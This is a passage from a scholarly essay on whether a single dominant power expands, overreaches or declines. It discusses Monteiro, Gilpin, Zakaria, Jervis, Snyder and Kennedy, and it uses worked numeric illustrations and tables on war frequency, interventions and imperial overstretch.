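His figures also depend heavily on what one counts. In the same 2006 figures from Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States accounted for 46 per cent of world military spending, barely past the second turning point, but 66 per cent of spending by the seven major powers, far past it. By 2024 its share of world spending was about 37 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That would put it back in the range where others should be mobilising against it, except that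 many of the other big spenders are its allies. Annual spending also leaves out weapons bought in earlier years, and it is a poor measure of nuclear forces, which can protect a state whose share is tiny.

If the curve is roughly right, even a well-meaning state that wanted only its own safety might seek dominance, because the middle of the curve is the most dangerous place for a strong state to stay. A leader near the first turning point can stop there, as Britain did in Europe in 1815, or push on in the hope of reaching safety beyond 45 per cent. Fiammenghi regards both choices as rational.

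He also asks whether such a state could buy off the opposition with aid and other benefits, as the United States did with its money for European recovery after 1945. When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, each can have reason to cooperate today to keep the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. But a leader approaching dominance will soon have no need to pay, and the others can foresee this. They then have reason to resist while they still can, even if the payments continue. The leader's generosity during its rise therefore gives them little evidence about how it will behave once nobody can oppose it.

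### Whether one dominant power brings peace

A world in which nobody can balance the leading state might still be a good one. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with one great power is peaceful as well as durable. Great powers had often fought over which of them would lead, and having only one left removed that cause of war. In his view, no major power could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would risk making it an enemy. Washington also had the means and the motive to calm disputes among the others, since everyone knew that the side it backed would win.

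Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other while there is only one, but he argues that Wohlforth overlooked other wars. Using a standard list of wars between states, he counted how often great powers fought in three periods. A "great-power year" is one great power existing for one year, so six great powers add up to six great-power years every year.

| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
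|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of which at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The high figure in the last column rests on four wars: Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Most of the 13 years at war were spent fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq after the governments there had fallen. If we count only the years in which the United States was fighting another government's forces (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), the share drops to four years in 22, or 18 per cent, the same as before 1945. Monteiro's count also treats the two sides of the Cold War unevenly. Korea and Vietnam account for nearly all of the 14 years at war between 1946 and 1989, so the count must omit the Soviet Union's nine years in Afghanistan. Adding them would raise that period's figure from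 16 to about 26 per cent.

The number of wars per great-power year has a different flaw. It counts the First World War once, although nearly every great power fought in it, so a world with many great powers looks calmer than it was. Measured in calendar years, a new war involving a great power began about every four years before 1945, every 15 years during the Cold War, and every five and a half years after it. By this measure, wars were more frequent with one great power than with two, and somewhat less frequent than with many, though the period with one great power had no war comparable to the two world wars.

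Monteiro aims to identify how a unipolar world produces wars. He does not claim to have proved that unipolarity is the most violent arrangement, and he writes that the unipolar period is too short to test his theory. His explanation starts with what he calls minor powers, states too weak to deter the leader, which now have no second great power to protect them. After the 1991 war, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

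What happens next depends on the leader's strategy, and Monteiro describes three.

- **Defensive dominance.** The leader tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are. Minor powers on bad terms with it cannot be sure that it will stay so moderate, so they seek stronger defences and, if possible, nuclear weapons. The leader opposes this because a nuclear-armed opponent would be almost impossible to coerce, and it may attack before the weapons are ready. Other wars begin when a minor power makes a small gain and misjudges how much the leader will tolerate, as Iraq did in Kuwait.
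- **Offensive dominance.** The leader tries to change borders, alliances or the distribution of power in its own favour. It makes demands that threaten a minor power's survival, and the minor power refuses them. Each war also teaches other governments to arm faster. North Korean officials told the Americans that they had nuclear weapons about two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003.
- **Disengagement.** The leader goes home and leaves other regions to themselves. It fights less, but the states there compete with one another, and major powers may go to war. Monteiro has no cases to test this against, because the United States has not withdrawn from the world since 1989. He adds that a partial withdrawal would not help, since minor powers would still fear the leader's return.

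Defensive dominance is the strategy most relevant to a benign state, because a leader that follows it wants nothing that belongs to anyone else. War can still break out. A minor power cannot convincingly promise never to build a nuclear weapon, and the leader cannot convincingly promise never to attack, so each has a reason to act first. Even so, Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), recommends that the United States combine defensive dominance with acceptance of other powers' economic growth. He accepts frequent small wars in exchange for a lasting lead, judging by American interests and not by those of the countries where the wars take place.

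Beckley doubts that having only one great power causes these wars. The United States and the Soviet Union both fought weaker states repeatedly during the Cold War, so such wars seem to come from any large gap in strength between two enemies. He adds that no country has begun a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that every opponent Monteiro names began its programme during the Cold War. Syria may be an exception, since the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that a site Israel bombed there in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. But one doubtful case in more than two decades is far fewer than Monteiro's theory would lead one to expect.

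Beckley also argues that a sole great power has less reason to fight. When two great powers compete, a quarrel in a remote country can affect the standing of both, so neither feels able to ignore it. Without a rival, the leader can ignore such quarrels, and weaker states may believe it when it says it has no wish to fight over small stakes. Waltz expected a leader with little at stake to act capriciously, while Beckley expects that it will often not act at all. The same state can do both at different times. The United States hesitated for a long time over Bosnia, then fought three wars between 1999 and 2003. A small country on bad terms with it would have struggled to predict how it would respond.

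## How a state's interests expand as its power grows

Waltz and Beckley disagree about what a dominant state does when it has little at stake, but both treat the stakes as fixed. Many realists think a state's stakes grow with its power. A country without a navy may have opinions about who governs an island a thousand miles away, but it has no policy on it. Once the country has a fleet, the island's government becomes one of its interests, even though nothing on the island has changed. If these realists are right, a dominant state will seldom have little at stake.

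Growing power could expand a state's interests in two ways. It could make what the state always wanted easier to get, or change what the state wants and fears.

### Expansion until it stops paying

The American political scientist Robert Gilpin gave the argument that states expand as expansion becomes less costly its best-known form in "Growth and Expansion", a chapter of his book *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He assumes that a state will try to change the international system, by territorial, political and economic expansion, until the marginal costs of further change equal or exceed the marginal benefits. Marginal costs and benefits are those of the next step alone, so a government deciding whether to seize a fifth port compares what that port would cost with what it would bring in, however well the first four turned out.

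For a while, each gain supplies resources for further expansion. Gilpin observes that one state would end up ruling everyone if this continued indefinitely, but at some point each further step starts to cost more and return less. Rivals, distance and the difficulty of governing foreigners all raise the cost. A state that loses its last rival can therefore expand further, but it still reaches a point where it stops. In the chapter *Equilibrium and Decline*, Gilpin adds that the cost of holding the position then tends to grow faster than the economy that pays for it, which is the problem of imperial overstretch.

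A state can expand its interests without preying on others. Gilpin accepts that a state may use its power to change the system in ways that benefit everyone, or to shift wealth and power towards itself. A navy that clears pirates from a strait extends its country's reach and also benefits every merchant who uses the strait.

An invented example shows how much the rule can explain without any change in a state's character. Suppose a state can intervene abroad in ten places and values the results at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. While a rival resists, the burden of each intervention is 8 on the same scale, so only the two valued at 9 and 10 are worthwhile. If the rival collapses and the burden falls to 3, the seven valued at 4 or more become worthwhile, and the state's total net gain, by its own reckoning, rises from 3 to 28. Its goals are the same, but a neighbour who saw only its conduct might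 think it had turned aggressive.

The rule is hard to test on real governments because nobody can measure the benefits of expansion separately from the decisions they are meant to explain. If a state expands, one can always say its leaders must have thought it worthwhile. The rule is more useful for predicting what happens when costs plainly fall, as American costs did in 1991.

### What a benevolent state wants

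The scholar Arnold Wolfers distinguished two kinds of foreign policy goal in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). Possession goals are things a state wants to have or keep for itself, such as a province, a fishing ground or a trade privilege. Milieu goals concern conditions around it, such as peace among its neighbours, safe shipping or respect for international law. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann adds that milieu goals embody a conception of right and wrong.

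Weak states also have milieu goals, meaning that they want to shape conditions beyond their borders. Deliberating Democracy's *Arnold Wolfers*, a blog post on the concept, gives the example of a European state before the European Union that feels threatened by its surroundings and could respond by promoting institutions. But a weak state has to persuade others to join, while a dominant state can also force them.

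A benign leader's interests can grow with its power even if, as its defenders often point out, it wants no more territory. Territory is a possession goal, and a government that wants a province can stop once it has it. But a well-meaning state is most likely to pursue milieu goals, such as a peaceful and decent neighbourhood, which have no obvious end. There is always more to do, and the neighbourhood gets larger as the state's reach grows. Much of this may be good for the neighbours.

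Suppose the benefits in the example are the welfare of the people in the ten places, as the intervening state judges it. The state still intervenes twice with a rival and seven times without one. If its judgement is perfect, its good intentions matter a great deal to the people concerned, because a selfish state might carry out seven interventions that left all seven populations worse off, and a benevolent one never would. A rival to such a benevolent state is simply a misfortune, because the rival's resistance prevents five interventions that would have done 30 units of good.

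Now suppose that the benevolent state overestimates every benefit by the same amount. The table gives the true total benefit to people in the places where it intervenes, excluding the cost to the state.

| Overestimate of each benefit | Two interventions (rival resists) | Seven interventions (no rival) | How many of the seven do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 49 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 28 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
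| 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | −7 | 4 |

The two interventions do some good even when the state is badly wrong, because the high cost had ruled out all but the cases that seemed most beneficial. The seven include marginal cases, where a smaller mistake turns help into harm. Even so, people abroad are better off in total without the rival unless the state overestimates the benefits by 6 or more on a ten-point scale. With an overestimate of 5, the seven interventions do good overall, but the people in one of the places would have been better off left alone.

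The state itself gets into difficulty sooner. If it overestimates the benefit by 4, the true benefit of the seven is only 21, equal to their cost, and any larger overestimate means overreach. Errors in both directions would do less damage than a constant bias, but they would not fully cancel out, because a state tends to act where it has overrated the benefit and hold back where it has underrated it.

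The example understates the harm a rival can do. Resistance often takes the form of a war in the country where the state intervenes, so part of the cost of 8 would fall on the people the state meant to help. A rival may also resist a rescue as fiercely as a conquest. But good intentions don't reduce the number of interventions or correct the state's mistakes, and the people in the ten places still have no say.

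### American opportunities from 1865 to 1908

No historian could list such costs and benefits for a real country, but Fareed Zakaria did count opportunities to expand in *From Wealth to Power* (1998). According to Zakaria, the United States was the richest country in the world by 1885 but still a minor power by every military, political and diplomatic measure. He titled his chapter on those years "Imperial Understretch".

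Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* identifies 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 on which the United States could have expanded its influence abroad, in places including Canada, Iceland and the Dominican Republic. From 1865 to 1889 it took 6 of 22 opportunities, or 27 per cent. The most important were the purchase of Alaska in 1867 and the start of an ocean-going navy in the 1880s. From 1889 to 1908 it took 25 of 32, or 78 per cent, including the annexation of Hawaii and the seizure of Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain.

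Zakaria used these cases to compare two theories. Defensive realists hold that states want security and expand when something threatens them. Zakaria's own theory, state-centred realism, holds that leaders expand when they see state power growing. By state power he means the part of a nation's wealth that its government can collect and use. That part was small after the Civil War. State and local governments raised more revenue than the federal government did, and the Senate fought the president for control of foreign policy. William Seward, the secretary of state who bought Alaska, wanted much more territory but could not get it. By the 1890s the presidency, the civil service and the armed forces were all stronger.

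Zakaria judged that his theory explained 15 of the 22 early cases better than defensive realism did, that defensive realism explained 2 better, and that 5 were unclear. He found that when the United States faced threats from abroad in those years, it cut back instead of expanding.

The count supports the idea that interests follow power, with a qualification. Presidents in the quiet decades already wanted more influence as the economy grew, but the government could not pay for their plans. Zakaria regards this restraint as an aberration that needs explaining. The Mises Review, a libertarian journal, approves of it because the framers of the constitution deliberately made it hard for the national government to expand or go to war.

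Reviewers have found several weaknesses in Zakaria's argument. A reviewer for FEE, an American free-market institute, points to President James K. Polk, who pursued expansion vigorously in the 1840s with a national government far weaker than Grover Cleveland's in the 1880s (*From Wealth to Power*, 1999). Sabet, in a review also titled *From Wealth to Power*, thinks the argument is close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that the country could not expand until it had organised itself to do so. He adds that national power and state power are difficult to separate as causes, because in Zakaria's account economic growth produces the stronger state. Lynn-Jones, in *Realism and America's Rise* (1998), accepts that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their country's power increase, but is not convinced by the case against defensive realism.

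Counting the opportunities also requires judgement. Alaska counts as one, the same as the smallest item on the list, and a government that wants to expand will create opportunities that a reluctant one would never encounter. But the gap between the two periods is large enough to remain despite some of these problems. If four cases in each period had gone the other way, the shares would still have been 45 and 66 per cent.

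### Power as a condition and power as a cause

One country's history cannot show whether growing power is enough to produce growing ambition. Fordham (2011), in *Who wants to be a major power?*, tested this statistically, using data on the military capabilities that states built and on their diplomatic activity. He compared three explanations of why some states adopt the foreign policy of a major power. In the first, potential power is sufficient. The other two also require a trigger, either a growing threat from abroad or expanding economic interests there. He found that potential power alone was not sufficient, and that threats and economic interests both acted as triggers, though they seemed to lead to different kinds of mobilisation.

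Rudloff (2013) tested whether the major powers from 1820 to 2000 pursued power aggressively, as offensive realists believe, or only as much as their security required, as defensive realists believe. Neither theory had much support over the whole period. Defensive realism did better when the years before the First World War and the years after the Second were examined separately.

These results count against any claim that a state wants more simply because it has more. They are less reassuring about a dominant state than they look, because power may help produce the triggers. A richer country usually trades and invests in more places, and so has more to lose abroad. Fordham makes a related point in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. Trade gives partners a reason to keep the peace with each other, but it can also encourage a state to intervene against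 a third country, or a faction inside the partner country, that endangers the trade. The major powers in Rudloff's data also had rivals of comparable strength for all but about the last ten of the 180 years.

### Fear that grows with reach

Robert Jervis argued that the other trigger, threat, does not fade even when a state has no rival left. In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World* (2006), he asked why the United States, which had benefited so much from the existing international order, was behaving like a revolutionary power three years after it invaded Iraq.

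Part of Jervis's answer is that a hegemon that has established order within its sphere feels threatened by whatever lies outside it. "Frontiers can be expanded, but doing so just recreates them," he writes. Rome never managed to settle its borders, even though it had no equal. Britain set up trading posts in Africa and Asia, found the surrounding land disorderly, and took over more of it than planned, partly to keep rivals out and partly to impose order. In his view, the American frontier is ideological but works the same way. Because the United States has interests everywhere, its leaders worry that a change in one region will damage their position in another. They worry about China partly because the order they lead extends to China's borders.

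He adds that when great threats disappear, lesser ones take their place in people's minds. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed fewer people than die on American roads in a month, yet many Americans came to think of terrorism as a danger on the scale of the Cold War.

This goes further than Gilpin's rule, because here the benefits change as well as the costs. After carrying out seven of the ten interventions in the earlier example, the state has troops and friendly governments near the three places it had ignored, and disorder there now threatens those troops and governments. Suppose this adds 2 to the value of each remaining intervention, so that they are worth 3, 4 and 5. Two of them are now worth more than their cost of 3, so the total rises to nine, even though the state is no greedier and intervening is no cheaper.

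A dominant state is also tempted to act while it can. Its leaders may doubt that they can preserve the present order, and prefer to change the world themselves before somebody else does. Jervis finds this reasoning in the Bush administration, which held that only a world of democracies would be safe for the United States. If that were true, making other countries democratic now would protect Americans even after their country's lead had shrunk. Jervis thinks that Bush and many of his colleagues sincerely believed this and expected nearly everyone to benefit, so good intentions were one of their motives for remaking the system.

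The same ambition made legal restraint unattractive. Washington claimed a right to wage preventive war that it denied to others. It also rejected the International Criminal Court, partly because its own soldiers would be doing the most dangerous work and would be the obvious targets for prosecution. Jervis doubts that a state attempting so much could live by rules that apply equally to everyone. He made the argument in general terms in *Unipolarity* (2009), and the later book version opens by arguing that a sole great power is likely to be hard to restrain, however benign its intentions or system of government.

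Structure is only part of his explanation. He also gives weight to Bush's religious conviction and liking for grand gestures, and to an old American belief that other countries would become liberal democracies if someone removed their oppressors. He expects that Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union would have behaved very differently as the sole great power.

### The case for a satisfied leader

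The opposing view is that the leading state has more reason than any other to leave things as they are. Jervis himself sets out this view and says that common sense and most academic thinking support it. The United States gained from the dollar's central place in world finance, the spread of English and its own ability to block most political initiatives that would harm it. International law also tends to favour whichever state was strongest when governments wrote it, and it saves the leading state much of the effort of making others comply.

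American policy in the 1990s fits this view fairly well. Jervis describes George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton as defenders of the status quo who used force to prevent or reverse shocks such as Iraq's seizure of Kuwait and Serbian violence in the Balkans. Critics blamed Clinton for doing too little about the genocide in Rwanda. The distribution of power was much the same in 1998 as in 2003, so it cannot by itself explain why the United States tried to transform the Middle East in 2003.

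The status quo that a dominant state defends may cover most of the world. Jervis quotes a draft Pentagon strategy from 1992 that called for armed forces so strong that nobody would think of competing with them. It also called for Washington to deal with problems that mattered to other states, so that those states would not need strong forces of their own. A government that follows such advice has a stake in almost every regional quarrel, even if it does not want to change anything. This is close to the strategy that Monteiro calls defensive dominance, which can still lead to war.

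Other countries have grown rich without becoming ambitious. *Territorial expansion and great power behavior during the Cold War* (Motin 2025) examines why rising powers have so rarely resorted to arms since 1945. Japan and West Germany became two of the world's largest economies during the Cold War but did not try to build military power to match. They are good evidence that wealth alone does not create ambition, which agrees with Fordham's result. But both depended on American protection and faced a far stronger Soviet Union, so their restraint is little evidence of how a state would behave if no other state were stronger.

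The United States before 1889 comes closer, at least within the Americas, where no neighbour could match it. Zakaria attributes its restraint largely to domestic causes. That restraint lasted about 25 years, until the government grew strong enough to do what its presidents had wanted all along.

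## Strategic myths and the domestic sources of overexpansion

By Gilpin's rule, a state stops expanding when the next step would cost more than it brings in. In the first half of the twentieth century, Germany and Japan instead kept attacking until they had lost their conquests, their armies and, for a time, their independence. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often harm themselves this way and traced the problem to domestic politics. In every case he studied, the direct cause was a belief that the country could be safe only if it expanded. Powerful groups at home profited from that belief and kept it alive.

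### The myths

Snyder, an American political scientist, calls this belief the central myth of empire and finds three assumptions behind it. The first is that gains and losses are cumulative, so one conquest makes the next easier and one small defeat leads to a large one. The second is that the attacker has the advantage, and the third is that threats make other countries more cooperative. Anyone who accepts all three will think that the balance of power works in reverse, so that a country makes itself safer by frightening its neighbours.

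In 1898, for example, British leaders feared that a handful of French explorers would claim Fashoda, an outpost on the upper Nile. They thought France might then dam the river and ruin Egypt, Egyptians might revolt, and Britain might lose the Suez Canal, then India, and finally its whole economy. Snyder thinks no step in this chain withstands scrutiny, yet even Lord Salisbury, a sceptical prime minister, accepted it. Britain and France came close to war.

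Snyder returned to the subject in *Imperial Temptations* (2003), an essay on the Bush administration's case for preventive war. He listed eight myths and compared them with what Americans were then saying about Iraq.

| Myth | What believers think | Earlier example | Argument about Iraq, 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive advantage | Attack is the best defence | Germany's plan to defeat France quickly in 1914 | The official strategy said "our best defense is a good offense" |
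| Power shifts | Fight now, before the enemy grows stronger | German leaders wanted war before Russia's army improved | Remove Saddam Hussein before he gets nuclear weapons |
| Paper tigers | The enemy is deadly but will crumple if hit | Japan expected Pearl Harbor to discourage the Americans | Nobody can deter Saddam, but his officers will disobey him |
| Bandwagons | Others join whoever looks strongest | Soviet pressure on Berlin and Cuba | If America leads, others will follow |
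| Big stick | Threats win friends | German threats to France over Morocco | Threats to act alone will bring allies into line |
| Falling dominoes | One small loss brings on the rest | Fashoda | Inaction will show that the world has lost its will |
| El Dorado and manifest destiny | Conquest pays, or civilises | German hopes for riches in central Africa | Some commentators expected an oil windfall, and officials promised democracy |
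| No trade-offs | Every argument points the same way | Advocates of empire who used the whole list | The war will be cheap, popular with Arabs and good for democracy |

Some of these beliefs are sometimes true, as when many states sided with Napoleon. Snyder calls them myths mainly because other states tend to combine against an aggressor, and that reason is weakest when a state is too strong for anyone to oppose. If Fiammenghi is right that the others eventually give up and join such a state, force does then win allies. Snyder considered a similar possibility in 2003 and replied that a leader can create the equivalent of a hostile alliance by taking on many opponents at once, as Napoleon and Hitler did, and that weak states may turn to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction as their only defence.

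### How interest groups build a policy of expansion

An empire greatly benefits only a few people. Arms makers get orders, officers get commands and colonial traders get protected markets. Each group is usually too small to get its way alone, so the groups trade support for one another's projects, a practice political scientists call logrolling.

This can go wrong even for the groups themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has three such groups, and each wants a programme worth 6 to it. Each programme costs every group 1 and the rest of the population 10. If the groups back one another, each receives 6 and pays 3, so each gains 3, while everyone else loses 30. Now suppose each programme angers a different neighbour. The three neighbours form an alliance, and the danger leaves every group another 5 worse off. Each group is now 2 worse off than if nobody had built anything. Yet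 a group that gave up its own programme would lose 6 and save 1, and would still pay for the other two. Even if the danger vanished entirely, saving it another 5, the group would be no better off, so none has a reason to go first.

Germany before 1914 is Snyder's clearest case. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. The army wanted a plan for rapid attack, which threatened France. No group set out to fight all three powers, but together their policies helped to unite these powers against Germany.

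These groups could hardly ask the public to pay for their orders and commands, so they argued that the nation's survival required them. They also controlled much of the information. The German army and navy kept secret internal documents that showed flaws in their war plans. The directors of the steelmaker Krupp subsidised the Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet. When a civilian planning board in Japan pointed out contradictions in the militarists' ideas, the regime fired the board's experts.

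Over time many people, including some of the groups' own members, come to believe what the groups tell them, a process the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls "blowback". Snyder describes the Kaiser's ministers as conscious manipulators, but a younger generation believed them, and the Nazi movement grew out of that generation. *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a blog post, describes how blowback could happen in a country where heavy industry and the armed forces dominate politics. Even if none of these groups wants a war, their combined demands can produce a more xenophobic ideology than any of them intended.

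Blowback weakens the case for trusting a state because its leaders are sincere. A government of true believers may want only to protect its people and still carry out a policy that cynics invented for profit. It may also be harder to dissuade than a cynical government.

### Five great powers and three kinds of government

Snyder expects the danger to depend on how a country divides power at home. He expects the worst overexpansion in a cartelised system, where a few narrow groups share control of the state, because the government has to satisfy them all. In a unitary system, a dictator or single ruling party has more reason to count the total cost, but nobody can correct a leader whose ideas are wrong. He expects milder mistakes and earlier retreats in a democracy, because the voters who pay for expansion can vote the government out.

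He traces these differences partly to when each country industrialised. Britain and the United States industrialised early, and power was widely shared there. Germany and Japan industrialised later, and large firms, landowners and the armed forces held much of the power. The Soviet Union industrialised last, under one party.

His five cases broadly fit. Germany and Japan were the most extreme and persisted even as their policies failed. Britain overreached in Victorian times, but after the costly Boer War it settled its quarrels with France and Russia to concentrate on Germany. In the United States, the Cold War consensus united politicians who cared most about Europe with others who cared most about Asia, and the country took on commitments in both regions. It then blundered into Vietnam but later withdrew.

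Hitler fits Snyder's theory less well, because he was a dictator and no cartel of interest groups made him invade the Soviet Union. Snyder explains Hitler's expansion as blowback from the propaganda of the Kaiser's time. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if it can explain a war by institutions that the country no longer has. Bismarck is also hard for the theory to explain, because he governed under the same constitution as his reckless successors and refused his generals' requests for preventive war. The Soviet Union learned from its failures without free elections, and Britain and France were both democracies when they nearly fought at Fashoda.

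### Dividing voters at home

All five great powers in the 1991 book had strong rivals. Snyder later studied a state that had none, in a 2009 article with Robert Shapiro and Yaeli Bloch-Elkon, two scholars of public opinion (Farrell summarised a 2007 draft in *Democracy and Unipolarity* that year). Snyder and his colleagues argue that for a dominant state the costs of a war are indirect and slow to appear, so politicians can interpret them as they like and domestic motives have more room to shape policy. Dominance does not dictate a policy, and the United States could also have acted pragmatically, or taken up moral causes and dropped them when they became expensive. The attacks of September 2001 made indifference impossible and a war in Afghanistan unsurprising, but did not require an invasion of Iraq.

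According to one argument, the invasion happened partly because Republicans needed a wedge issue, one that holds a party's own voters together and splits the other side's. Most voters wanted expensive welfare programmes, which clashed with the tax cuts for high earners that the party's core supporters wanted. Abortion had served as the wedge issue, but it had won the party fewer votes since 1996, and national security took its place. Democrats tried to sound just as tough but could not overcome the Republican advantage.

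Snyder and his coauthors think Republican leaders believed in the policy and were also used to campaigning this way. They do not allege a cynical plot. In 2003 Snyder thought the administration's talk of spreading democracy sounded like insincere public relations, so his later view is closer to that of Jervis, who thought Bush was sincere.

Shapiro and Bloch-Elkon set out survey evidence in The National Interest's *Foreign Policy, Meet the People* (2008).

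| War | Gap between Republicans and Democrats in support |
|---|---|
| Korea | No more than 20 points |
| Vietnam | 5 points on average |
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | About 20 points on average |
| Iraq, after the first few months | At least 40 points, and often far more |

Surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found a similar change among political and other leaders. The share who called superior military power a "very important" goal was 31 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 1998, and 49 points higher in 2004. Until 2002, Democratic leaders were more supportive of promoting democracy abroad. By 2004, after Bush had made it a reason for the war, Republican leaders were more supportive by 14 points. The swing suggests that many people adopted their president's reasons after he had chosen the policy.

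This is good evidence that Iraq divided Americans more than earlier wars had, but weaker evidence that leaders went to war to divide them. Both parties' voters supported the invasion at first, and the gap between them became most visible when the occupation went badly. Americans were also growing more partisan in general. The gap between the parties in approval of the president was 36 points in 1972, 52 in 1988 and 71 in 2004, so almost any unsuccessful war in 2003 would have divided Americans more than Vietnam did.

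It is also uncertain whether the loss of a rival made foreign policy more partisan. Kupchan and Trubowitz (2007), in *Dead Center*, agree that it did, because the Soviet threat had imposed some political discipline. But in figures published by the SSRC, an American social science organisation, at least nine-tenths of each party voted against the other in only 4 per cent of 678 major congressional votes on foreign policy between 1991 and 2014. Many less extreme splits would fail this test, but the figure is not evidence that politicians generally used foreign policy as a partisan weapon.

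### Whether the pressure comes from outside

In a 1992 review of *Myths of Empire*, Fareed Zakaria questioned Snyder's assumption that the international system rewards moderation. This assumption leads Snyder to look for a domestic cause whenever a great power is immoderate. But if anarchy itself encourages states to seek influence, expansion is normal and does not require a myth to explain it.

History partly supports this objection. Expansion made Russia, Britain and the United States stronger for long periods. Snyder himself admires Bismarck, who united Germany through war without frightening the other powers into resisting. Since expansion sometimes benefits a state, a government that tries it and fails may still have taken a reasonable risk. Snyder defines an empire as a powerful state that uses force to expand beyond the point where the costs begin to rise sharply. But the next gain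 can still be worth more than it costs after that point, and by Gilpin's rule such a state is right to continue.

However, bad luck cannot explain contradictory beliefs like those of Japan's leaders, who thought that the United States was so aggressive that they needed a huge empire to resist it, and so timid that one blow would keep it from fighting. A careful gambler would not hold both beliefs. Such states also caused some of the outside pressure they faced. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor under an American oil embargo, but the embargo was a response to Japan's earlier conquests. Domestic coalitions better explain why some great powers could not stop expanding, though international pressure may explain why great powers want to expand in the first place.

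The same dispute continues over the Iraq War. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) reviews two decades of scholarship and finds that researchers still disagree about whether security or primacy was the stronger motive. Both motives concern the country's position in the world, so neither requires a domestic wedge issue.

### What a missing rival adds

If Snyder is right, a lack of rivals permits overreach but does not cause it. Germany, Japan and the other states he studies overexpanded despite opposition from strong rivals, because groups at home wanted expansion. A dominant state without such groups might show restraint, so structural realists cannot treat a state's institutions as a detail.

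The absence of a rival still affects how a state learns, because a state that loses little by believing a myth has little reason to notice that the myth is false. In the earlier example, ten possible interventions are worth 1 to 10 to the state, and each costs 8 with a rival and 3 without. Suppose a myth makes every intervention look half as costly as it is. The state with a rival now intervenes six times instead of twice, and its net result falls from a gain of 3 to a loss of 3. The state without a rival intervenes nine times instead of seven, and its gain falls only from 28 to 27.

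Voters are usually expected to correct this problem, and Farrell reports that support for the Iraq war did fall among most Democrats and independents. But correction was slow. After the Republicans lost Congress in 2006, Bush, who could not run again, sent more troops. Farrell adds that democratic politics may correct a failed war of aggression, but there is no obvious reason it would correct a successful one. In a later summary of his work for the academic website E-International Relations, Snyder says that mature democracies can escape violent competition among themselves. That offers little reassurance to a weak country that is not a democracy, or to one whose losses do not affect the dominant state's voters.

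## Imperial overstretch and whether great powers cut back in time

If voters are slow to stop a dominant state from overreaching, the expense may stop it instead. Waltz forecast that American dominance would be short, partly because he thought dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. If he was right, other countries can simply wait for unbalanced power to end.

### Kennedy's mechanism

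The historian Paul Kennedy made the idea of imperial overstretch famous in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that a country's military strength depends in the long run on how its economy compares with those of its rivals, and that economies grow at different speeds.

A country that grows quickly, through trade or new technology, can afford larger forces and acquires colonies, allies and sea routes to protect. Protecting them takes money that might have gone into factories or schools. Rivals with less to protect invest more, copy the leader's methods and grow faster. The leader keeps the commitments it made at its peak and eventually can no longer defend them all at once. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch. He thought that declining powers usually react by spending more on arms, which leaves them less to invest.

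The leader's military burden can grow even if it takes on nothing new. Suppose its income is 100 and grows by 1.5 per cent a year, while its rival's income is 50 and grows by 3.5 per cent. The rival spends a tenth of its income on its armed forces, and the leader has to match that sum to keep what it has.

| Year | Leader's income | Rival's income | Leader's defence cost | Share of leader's income |
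|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 145 | 118 | 11.8 | 8.1% |
| 50 | 211 | 279 | 27.9 | 13.3% |

If each extra percentage point of income spent on defence also slows the leader's growth by a tenth of a point, the share after 50 years is about 16 per cent.

The result depends on the rival. Without one, the same commitments, still costing 5 a year, fall to 2.4 per cent of the leader's income after 50 years. In the New York Review of Books's summary of Kennedy's thesis, the cost of fending off challengers drained one dominant power after another. A state with unbalanced power has no challenger of that size, so Kennedy's mechanism gives the least reason to expect decline in the case that most worries structural realists.

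### Spain and Britain

Habsburg Spain is one of Kennedy's main cases. Charles V and Philip II, who ruled lands on four continents in the sixteenth century, could seriously hope to dominate Europe. They and their successors fought the Dutch, the Ottomans and the French, often at the same time. In a working paper on debt and military power, the British historian Niall Ferguson reports that the Spanish crown devoted an average of 75 per cent of its spending to its armed forces between 1556 and 1659 (Ferguson (2025), in *Ferguson's Law*). American silver supplied only about a fifth of the crown's income in the sixteenth century, and the nobles and clergy paid little tax, so it borrowed.

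The Spanish crown defaulted on part of its debt eight times between 1557 and 1662. It usually did so by forcing its bankers to swap short-term loans for long-term bonds, so the stock of bonds kept growing. It rose 3.4-fold between 1594 and 1687, while revenue stagnated. By then Spain had lost Portugal, recognised Dutch independence and ceded territory to France.

Britain's decline was slower. By Kennedy's figures, its share of the world's manufacturing fell from about 23 per cent in 1880 to under 14 per cent in 1913, as the United States and Germany grew faster. Yet the empire kept expanding, and in 1923 it covered nearly a quarter of the world's land. That year Britain spent 7.5 per cent of its national income on interest on its debts, most of them from the First World War, and no more than 3 per cent on its armed forces. In 1889 it had committed to keeping a navy that could match the next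 two largest combined, but in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it accepted parity with the American fleet alone.

Both countries had strong rivals throughout, so neither case shows how long a state can hold too many commitments when nobody can attack them.

### Gurr and Wesson on concentrated power

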